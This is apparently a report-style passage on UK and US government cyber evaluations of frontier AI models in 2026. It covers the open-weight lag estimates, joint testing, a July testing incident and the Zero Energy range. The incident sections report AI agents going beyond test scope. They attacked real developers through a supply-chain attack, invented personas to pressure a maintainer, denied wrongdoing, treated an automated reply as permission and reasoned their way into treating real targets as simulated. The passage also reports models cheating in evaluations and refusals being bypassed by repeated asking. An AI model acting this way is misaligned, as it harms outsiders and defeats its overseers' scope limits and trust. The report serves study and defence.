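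### What "preliminary" leaves out

NIST attributed the narrow choice of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" and gave no further explanation. The choice may have been narrow because the weights were not yet public. Testing a model on another company's servers shows that company the test, and a government would not want to show its private tasks. ExploitBench is already public, so using it would reveal little.

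The assessment includes no results from AISI's own suite of capture-the-flag tasks. It also did not measure how much Kimi K3 helps a human attacker, or how well it would perform against a network with active defenders. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was broader, covering software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyber.

AISI intended to test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once Moonshot had released the weights. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. NIST updated the assessment in August, but as of 25 November AISI's list of publications contained no follow-up.

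### What changes when the weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, an evaluation unit can download them and test the model on its own computers, without the developer's permission and without showing anyone its tasks. It can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, whereas the developer of a closed model may change or withdraw it. The unit can also retrain the model to see what a determined attacker might make it do.

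Attackers have the same freedom. Developers of closed models can monitor how people use them, block dangerous requests with filters and ban users, but none of this works on a copy that runs on someone else's machine. Users can also remove the model's refusals, though sometimes repeating a request is enough. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times until it complied.

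An open-weight model can't be withdrawn once its weights are out, so the best time to act on a test finding is before their release. The institutes had eleven days before Kimi K3's weights came out and used seven of them for the assessment. Even during that period, they could only have asked Moonshot to delay the release.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identified significant gaps in how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice deal with models of this kind. Developers can instead make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot tried this in October with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyber-related material from the training data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the changes, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. No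 independent body had verified the figures, and the model still outperformed its predecessor despite the changes.

Such a reduction also may not last, because users can train the missing skills back in. AISI studied the same approach in open-weight biology models in October 2026 and found that it worked but might not withstand further training. Cyber skills may be even harder to leave out because they overlap so much with ordinary programming.

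Open weights also help defenders, who can use the models to examine their own code without sending it to an outside company. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the AI company Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026.

### How AISI estimated the lag

Governments may still be able to predict roughly when an open-weight model will reach a given level of cyber ability. They can base the prediction on AISI's estimate, published in July 2026, that the best open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

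AISI tests an open model, finds the closed frontier model with the most similar results, and counts the months between their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each task in the 70-task version of its capture-the-flag suite, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs at "The Last Ones".

| Open model | Test | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Capture-the-flag tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
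| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Capture-the-flag tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | none; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The last row falls outside the published range of 4 to 7 months. V4-Pro did worse on the cyber range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when it came out. The published figure therefore describes the best open model available. That is the right model for a government to watch, because attackers can choose which model they download.

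The capture-the-flag matches stayed the same when AISI repeated the comparison with its full suite and 50 million tokens, so they don't depend on the small token budget. AISI considered the range comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the lag will hold. Both open models matched closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would repeat the jump in ability that came with those two. The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. Its average on the range was close to that of Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, which fits the estimate. Its one complete run came only three months after Mythos Preview's first, which suggests a shorter lag, but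 Kimi K3 was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

Open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either Opus model. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. So when an ability reaches open models, it may also reach attackers who couldn't afford it before.

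### Planning defences around the lag

A government can treat each result from a closed model as advance notice of what open models may soon be able to do. Mythos Preview was announced in early April 2026, and an open model of similar ability might appear four to seven months later, between early August and early November. Planning for the early date makes sense because being ready too soon does much less harm than being ready too late.

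Defenders can then compare that date with how long each defensive measure takes. An organisation can install security updates or take an unneeded service off the internet well within four months. Replacing an old control system in a hospital or power station can take years, so that work has to start before any model has shown the relevant ability. The lag is most useful for work that takes weeks or months, such as using the best closed models to find flaws in important software and then fixing them. Defenders need access to those models to do this, and Schneier objected to Anthropic's short list of partners partly for that reason.

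The lag has shrunk since 2025, so a plan based on last year's figure would already be too slow. Attackers could also avoid the lag by getting around a closed model's safeguards or stealing its weights.

### Joint testing before Kimi K3

The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research and access to models. They published two joint evaluations that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The institutes tested both models before release, so they depended on the developers' cooperation.

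A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began joint exercises at about the same time. Governments set it up in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Its first two exercises took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The third, whose results were published in July 2025, was the first to test AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the half on cyber-attacks.

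*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise meant to find out how to test models. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, identified only as "Model E" and "Model F", on two public sets of hacking exercises. CyBench has 40 professional-level tasks, and the easier InterCode has 79. All three teams began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time to see what difference it made. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

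### Why results are hard to compare

Most of the changes mattered less than the participants had expected. Changing the model's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success. The choice of test made the biggest difference, since both models did far better on InterCode than on CyBench. Two institutes using different tests could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model.

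The teams gave both models the same "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is, but other settings that limit this randomness differed between the two models. When the teams raised the temperature, one model got worse and the other hardly changed. The published report is inconsistent about which model got worse. It is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the summary of findings. Mistakes like this are easy to make when several teams divide up the testing, analysis and writing.

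Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. A keyword search found signs of them, such as a missing file, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The tasks were still solvable, but some of the failures may have been due more to the test computer than to the model. If one team repairs such a fault and another does not, their scores will differ, and neither team will be able to tell why from the totals.

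Chance also affected the results. On 57% of the InterCode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The figure for Model E was 49%. With only one attempt at each task, two teams with identical equipment could easily have got different scores. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Success rates also don't measure how much effort a model needs. When the teams removed one programming tool, the models usually found a workaround, but on InterCode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens as before and Model F used 120 times as many. In failed attempts, Model F often stopped early, while Model E kept going until it ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on CyBench. Doubling Model E's token limit barely helped.

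Neither model in the exercise gained much beyond one million tokens, but within months newer models could use far larger token budgets. If the network had set a common limit based on this result, its members would all soon have underestimated new models. The participants instead recommended that testers first try several limits on a similar model, then set the final limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping.

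AISI and CAISI avoided conflicting scores by publishing one set of results for Kimi K3. This gave readers a clear answer, but nobody could see whether the institutes would have reached the same one working separately.

### The international network since 2025

The network has since shifted its focus further towards measurement and dropped "safety" from its name. At the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, some members opposed a proposal to rename it, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. After a meeting in San Diego that December, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US remains a member.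 CAISI, which hosted the San Diego meeting, described its aims in the network as advancing American interests and "gold-standard measurement science" (CAISI, 2026).

The network's main product so far is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for organisations that test other companies' models, which it completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. According to the guide, testers should always mark answers in the same way, but whether they should also give every model the same instructions and settings depends on what they want to find out. Identical settings show how models compare under those conditions, but a set-up that suits one model may understate what another can do. A government worried about misuse mostly wants to know the most a model can do, since attackers will adjust their own set-up until it works.

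The guide is only a starting point for cyber testing because it leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a human. It therefore does not cover the problems specific to cyber ranges. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) named agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

Members are also discussing how much to publish. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets. The Kimi K3 assessment was less open than that because it did not name its comparison models. Other members can still repeat part of it because ExploitBench and Kimi K3's weights are public.

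## The UK institute's testing incident and its new security rules, July to October 2026

AISI began a routine comparison of two cyber ranges on 25 July 2026, two days after it and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3. AISI stopped the test on 28 July, when it discovered that AI agents had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. It published an account of the incident in August, paused its highest-risk cyber tests and spent about two months making its testing site safer.

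### What the agents did

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times across a new range and an existing one to compare the two. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, according to OpenAI (2026), one of the companies whose models took part. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

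According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model that followed Mythos Preview, took 17 of them across nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
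| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would overstep elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and some agents found and reused accounts that other agents had left behind.

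In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people use. The agent submitted the code to an open-source project and invented several people to press one of the project's maintainers into approving it. The maintainer refused. When another user objected in public, the agent denied wrongdoing and submitted a new version of the malicious code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent had mistaken two real developers for targets in the exercise because of coincidental matches in what it found online.

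Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people and tried to trick other people's AI coding tools into running malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol used account access that another company's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside service providers and put attack files on the internet. OpenAI knew of no evidence that any real system had picked up those files.

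AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert, rather than because of any technical barrier. One member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

### How AISI found out and what it disclosed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the code it had submitted. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

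That hour counts from the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so AISI may have missed it for as long as three days. AISI had no system for watching what the agents did during a run, so it found the activity through general network monitoring. If the traffic had looked more ordinary, AISI might have learned of the attack only from the targets. In a statement on the year's testing incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear response plans, and warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

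AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it, and OpenAI published its own account the next day. Before going public, AISI had also notified GitHub, which hosts the open-source project. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left there and warned the users it had dealt with. AISI planned an independent review by METR but had not yet settled its scope. It also began searching old tests for similar behaviour and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time of iTnews' report.

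AISI usually says little about its high-risk tasks, but it published a technical report with extracts from the model's reasoning and acknowledged its own mistakes. In several runs, a faulty prompt had made the agent believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. Near-impossible tasks may well push models towards breaking rules, but some agents went beyond the scope even with correct instructions. The prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. It had no rules on internet use because AISI had thought them unnecessary for models with alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends.

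AISI already had reason to doubt this. Four days before the test began, it had reported that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations, counting any out-of-scope or prohibited action as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When a model has open internet access, this kind of cheating can affect people outside the test as well as distort the results.

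### Why the internet was on

Real attackers can download tools, read software manuals and look up newly reported flaws. A model tested without internet access may fail because it lacks a program that any criminal could quickly download, and the government would then underestimate the model's abilities. AISI switches off safeguards for the same reason.

Any harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to take part in the test, and the risk grows as models improve. An open connection mattered little when agents could hardly finish a simple exercise, but a model that can take over a company network can do real damage with the same connection. Realistic testing is therefore most dangerous for the models where it is most useful. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable.

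A testing unit has two options between an open internet connection and none. It can let agents reach only approved addresses, or it can load the tools they are likely to need onto the range beforehand. Both options lose some realism, because evaluators cannot predict everything a capable attacker will look for. The loss may be tolerable, since AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the July test. In the first major range result after the pause, the Zero Energy test of December 2026, two models completed the range with the internet off, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

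Tests are hard to isolate from the internet. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed incidents that summer in which models reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated.

### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. The pause was its own decision, separate from the dispute that autumn over whether American developers could give it their newest models.

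The first change was to tighten control of internet access. AISI's staff must now justify access for each test instead of granting it by default, and AISI began building finer network controls into its ranges. This change would have done the most to prevent the July incident, because an agent that can reach only a few approved addresses cannot submit code to a stranger's project or message its maintainer.

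AISI also promised real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Anthropic built a similar system after pausing its own tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the system checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such monitoring could have cut AISI's delay from days to minutes, but only if it detected the misconduct. Detection is difficult in a cyber test because the agent's job is to attack things, and a forbidden attack may look much like a permitted one.

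The remaining change was to how AISI designs its tests. Evaluators must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance how far it could get. They must also check that each task is described correctly and that the model can solve it by the intended route. These checks address the faulty prompt, but not the agents that misbehaved when their instructions were correct.

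The NCSC, the UK's cyber authority, helped AISI with the work of protecting itself. According to AISI, the support covered technical security and how staff make decisions about risk during a test.

On 1 October AISI announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It described the changes as a first phase, and some of its testing remained on hold.

### What a secure testing site requires

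Much of the earlier research on containing AI agents focused on whether they could break out. In March 2026 AISI released a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape from a sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which they run. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it and identified a member of staff. Early in July it used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. In the July incident, however, the agents did not try to break out of the sandbox but used a connection that AISI had deliberately opened. A secure site therefore needs both a strong sandbox and a review of what a much more capable model could do with each permission.

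The site also has to keep the agents apart. AISI ran each agent in its own virtual machine, but agents in different runs still found one another's accounts and notes on the public internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked up access that a rival company's model had left there. An agent can then benefit from an earlier agent's misconduct, in which case its results no longer measure only its own ability.

The agents worked through a weekend, as 25 July was a Saturday. A unit that leaves long tests running overnight or at weekends needs either monitoring that can halt them automatically or staff on duty who can stop them.

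Testing units need good records because they may discover a fault months after a test. AISI could search 40,000 old transcripts only because it had kept them. SC Media's commentary argued that every evaluation should leave a record of which configuration ran and who approved it. Without such a record, a unit that finds a faulty prompt cannot tell which of its published results the fault affected.

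A testing site also needs a procedure for warning outsiders, such as the model's developer and the people whose systems an agent may have touched. After the incident, OpenAI began reviewing how it agrees the scope of outside tests, how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, the conditions for stopping a test, and the rules for reporting an incident. AISI has a strong interest in satisfying such reviews, because if it cannot show that its site is secure, it may lose the access that makes its tests useful.

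In October, the American agencies CISA and the NSA led the development of voluntary guidance on securing the environments in which developers test frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

### Studying the behaviour in a simulation

After July, AISI needed to learn how readily other models would do the same thing, without letting them try it on the internet. It built a simulation with imitation websites, software projects and people, and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra there before the model's public release. The environment had no internet connection, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task, which put it in much the same position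 as the Mythos 5 agent in July, and watched what it did next. As in July, the cyber classifiers were off.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Like Mythos 5, Astra created false identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

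AISI also tested how changing the instructions affected Astra's behaviour, which is impossible with a real incident. Even when the instructions stated that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. The missing rule on internet use may have contributed to the July incident, but a testing unit cannot rely on such a rule to contain a model.

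Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor could have refused, which is a reason to have a person answer such requests, though this would not help with a model that never makes them.

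The main weakness of the method is that a model may detect that its surroundings are simulated. It might then behave worse because it infers that nobody can be hurt, or better because it infers that someone is watching. The rates could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of real conduct. They also apply only to models that start from a string of failures with their filters off, not to ordinary use. The comparison between the three models is more reliable, provided they were about equally likely to detect the simulation.

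On 23 October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had kept attacking real targets. In August it had been unable to say when, or whether, the agent understood that the targets were real. For the new study, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions up to a certain point and then let it continue. When they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When they asked whether the attack would be harmful, it answered that it would, and then went ahead. It mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse, which AISI called "motivated reasoning".

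Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In July's runs, Mythos 5 overstepped at all in only 21%. Much of the gap arises because the replays start after the model has already tried other methods and failed. Anthropic added that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

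The replays have the same weakness as the simulation. They presumably ran without a live connection, in which case a model would have been right to doubt that the target was real, regardless of the summary it was given. The July transcripts are harder to explain this way. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise afterwards.

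These methods also start from a known incident. AISI can now test every new model for the conduct that Mythos 5 showed, but it said that detecting failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open problem. It also warned that sandboxes and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

### Plans for the next incident

In July AISI ran the test, stopped it, investigated it and contacted the people affected. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would together develop ways to contain and respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. They will also look at how to support people affected by such incidents, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that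 serve us*. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, will lead a broader cross-government programme to strengthen defences against cyber-attacks.

The division of labour is fairly natural, because AISI can read the models' transcripts and the NCSC already deals with cyber incidents. Neither body can order a company to switch off an agent. Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta wanted the government to consider compulsory "kill switches" in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the planned law on protecting essential services.

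Narayan promised amendments to the same bill on identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and on making sure that someone can properly review the serious ones. Infosecurity Magazine observed that the value of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how "frontier" was defined. AISI's own incident would be a good test of the wording, because it caused no known harm, involved models in a form that the public cannot use, and took place inside a government body. A reporting duty limited to companies, or to actual damage, would not have applied to it.

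## The Zero Energy test of two OpenAI models, December 2026

On 1 December 2026, two months after resuming most of its testing, AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The first time AISI used the range, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the target in every run they finished. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

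### How AISI made the range

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. SpecterOps, which had worked on the earlier ranges, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the network has separate sections for office work, network management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators. Its protections include single sign-on, a workstation that administrators use only for sensitive tasks, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for signs of attack.

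The models started on a computer that had security tools and was connected to the network, but they had no login details. They had to gain control of the research section's Windows machines by recovering the password hash of its main administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an intruder can often use it in place of the password. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

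Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route to the target planted by its designers. With a planted route, evaluators know that a model can solve the range, and they can divide the route into steps to measure how far each model gets. But the model only has to find weaknesses that somebody has already thought of. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the Zero Energy network as having gone through a design review and threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attacker might get in. To succeed, a model had to find something that the people responsible for the defences had overlooked.

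Without a planted route, a failure is harder to interpret. "The Last Ones" has a planted route, so a model that fails there has missed it. Until a model solved Zero Energy, a failure there could have meant either that the model was weak or that the network was secure. AISI also counted a run as a success only if the model supplied the correct hash, so the pass-or-fail result does not show how close a failed run came to succeeding.

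The NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the target, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If so, the models found a route that experts had missed. However, the experts reviewed a design, while the models spent many hours attacking the finished network. A fairer comparison would give a team of human attackers the same starting point and the same time.

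### The results

| Model | Completed runs solved | Lower 95% bound on the true success rate | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | about 74% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | about 72% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – | – |

The bounds are calculated from AISI's counts with the same exact method as the intervals for the spring tests. When a model succeeds in all n attempts, the lower bound p is the solution of

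p^n = 0.025

For 12 attempts, p is 0.025^(1/12), or about 0.74, so a model with a true success rate below 74% would solve all 12 less than 2.5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem cut it short. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's bound to about 62%.

Both Astra models were therefore much more reliable on this network than Mythos Preview had been on an easier one in April, when it succeeded in three of ten attempts, a result compatible with a true success rate of at most 65%. But the bounds for the Astra models apply only to Zero Energy.

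GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 at OpenAI's public prices. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens. It took 64% less time and cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. When two models succeed in every run, time and cost are the main measures left for comparing them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, between 10 and 13 November. Twelve runs of that length would not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several copies of the network at once. A unit that wants results before a launch needs enough computers and staff to run tests in parallel.

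AISI also reported behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The new range may explain part of this, since a model has less reason to do original research when a range has a planted route. But it cannot explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same problem and never solved it.

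### What each limitation does to the result

The most serious limitation was a mistake in the range, where a router accepted connections that falsely appeared to come from inside the network. This let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over an outward-facing machine. According to Diario TI, AISI's own review had missed the mistake. AISI described the models as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", though they still had no login details.

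This may overstate the models' abilities, because they could skip breaking in. The result is weak evidence that they could enter a similar network from the internet. However, GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Real networks also contain mistakes of this sort, and finding them is part of an attacker's skill.

AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well in the range's virtual machines. Credential Guard makes it harder to steal login details from a computer's memory, so its absence may have made some of the models' steps towards the administrator account easier. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. In both respects, the range was too easy compared with a company that follows all the NCSC's advice, but not compared with one that is months behind on its updates.

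The range had automated defences but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, so the results also overstate the models' abilities, perhaps by a lot. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that attacks of this kind would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, an attack that began at six in the evening would finish at about half past nine the next morning. A security team on duty overnight would have many hours to notice it, but a team that works office hours might respond too late.

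Some evidence suggests that the models' ability to avoid detection has not kept pace with their ability to attack. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. If the same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra, success rates might be much lower on a range with active defenders than they were on Zero Energy.

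The goal was also narrower than a real attacker's. A criminal who obtains an administrator's password hash still has to steal data or stop systems from working. The narrower goal exaggerates the models' ability only slightly, because control of an administrator's account gives access to most of what an attacker would want.

Zero Energy's small network made the task easier, because a model had fewer machines to search and fewer details to track. But the task was harder in another way, because the network had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems, which are often the easiest way into a company. The network also ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins and security. Cloud services would change the attack, but the test cannot show whether they would make it harder.

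Testing with the safeguards disabled shows what the models can do, but someone using the public version could do less. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections and requires separate vetting for cybersecurity use, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

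That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still got through. An attacker who tried eight times would have roughly even odds of at least one success if every attempt had the same independent chance, but real attempts are not independent. A 15-hour attack also needs far more than one answer, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. The refusal rate alone therefore shows neither that the public model is safe nor that an attacker could easily repeat the Zero Energy result with it.

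Other conditions also limited the models' performance. AISI ran the tests with the internet off because of what it learned from its July incident. It also expected that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

### Whether the result is "a floor, not a ceiling"

The Jakarta Post reported that AISI called its findings a conservative estimate because the models' new behaviour led it to believe that their abilities probably went beyond what it had measured.

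The perfect score is a better reason to call the result a floor. A model that passes a test every time might have passed a much harder one, and Zero Energy cannot show how much harder. The models also had no internet access or human help. "Floor" is accurate for what they can do on this network, set up in this way.

The 74% success rate does not describe how often the models would succeed against a well-protected company, because the router mistake, the disabled protections and the absence of a security team all made success more likely. Without these conditions, the rate could be well below 74%, possibly zero for an attack that starts outside the network. According to Mathur, AISI acknowledged much of this, saying that a real attacker would still have to get past safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace any security team.

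AISI plans to build a new version of the range with stronger isolation between parts of the network, and to test models starting from both outside and inside it. If the models do as well from outside, the router mistake mattered little. If they fail from outside but succeed from inside, companies should put more effort into keeping intruders out. The new version will also need active defenders to measure how much a security team would change the result.

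### What the NCSC advised

In a post for the NCSC published the same day, Haigh called the result a significant step up. But in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, he said that the results did not prove "that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Both caveats follow from the limitations of the range.

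He then went further than AISI's measurements, and thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. The NCSC considered Zero Energy better protected than many real networks. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on both the test and the NCSC's knowledge of British companies, which outsiders cannot check.

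Haigh also expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so an equivalent open model would arrive between January and March 2027 if that lag held. AISI had warned that it might not hold after a sudden jump in ability. Haigh's wider range allows for that, but an organisation that plans around the end of 2027 could be most of a year late.

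He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to reconsider risks they had accepted. He said they should know which of their systems are connected to the internet and who is responsible for each. They should also replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they cannot update or monitor, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside. He also recommended continuous monitoring, passkeys, protected administrator accounts, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new and said that only the urgency had changed.

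Zero Energy already had some of these protections, such as a dedicated workstation for administrators, and the models got past them. Strong defences alone may not be enough, so the advice on monitoring and recovery matters more. The test did not show whether that advice would work, because nobody was monitoring the range as a security team would.

The week before the advice came out, an AI-assisted attack disabled several online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, leaving millions of people unable to manage their benefits for days, according to Qubit.

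### How AISI and the NCSC divide the work

AISI chose the test conditions, measured the models and published the limitations. The NCSC reviewed the network's design before the test and afterwards explained what potential victims should do. Each body had something the other lacked: AISI had access to unreleased models with their safeguards off, and the NCSC knew how British organisations protect their networks.

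The NCSC also judges how attackers use AI, which AISI cannot learn from a range. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* assesses the threat up to 2028. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the NCSC's annual review, concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Victims reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims being quicker to suspect AI.

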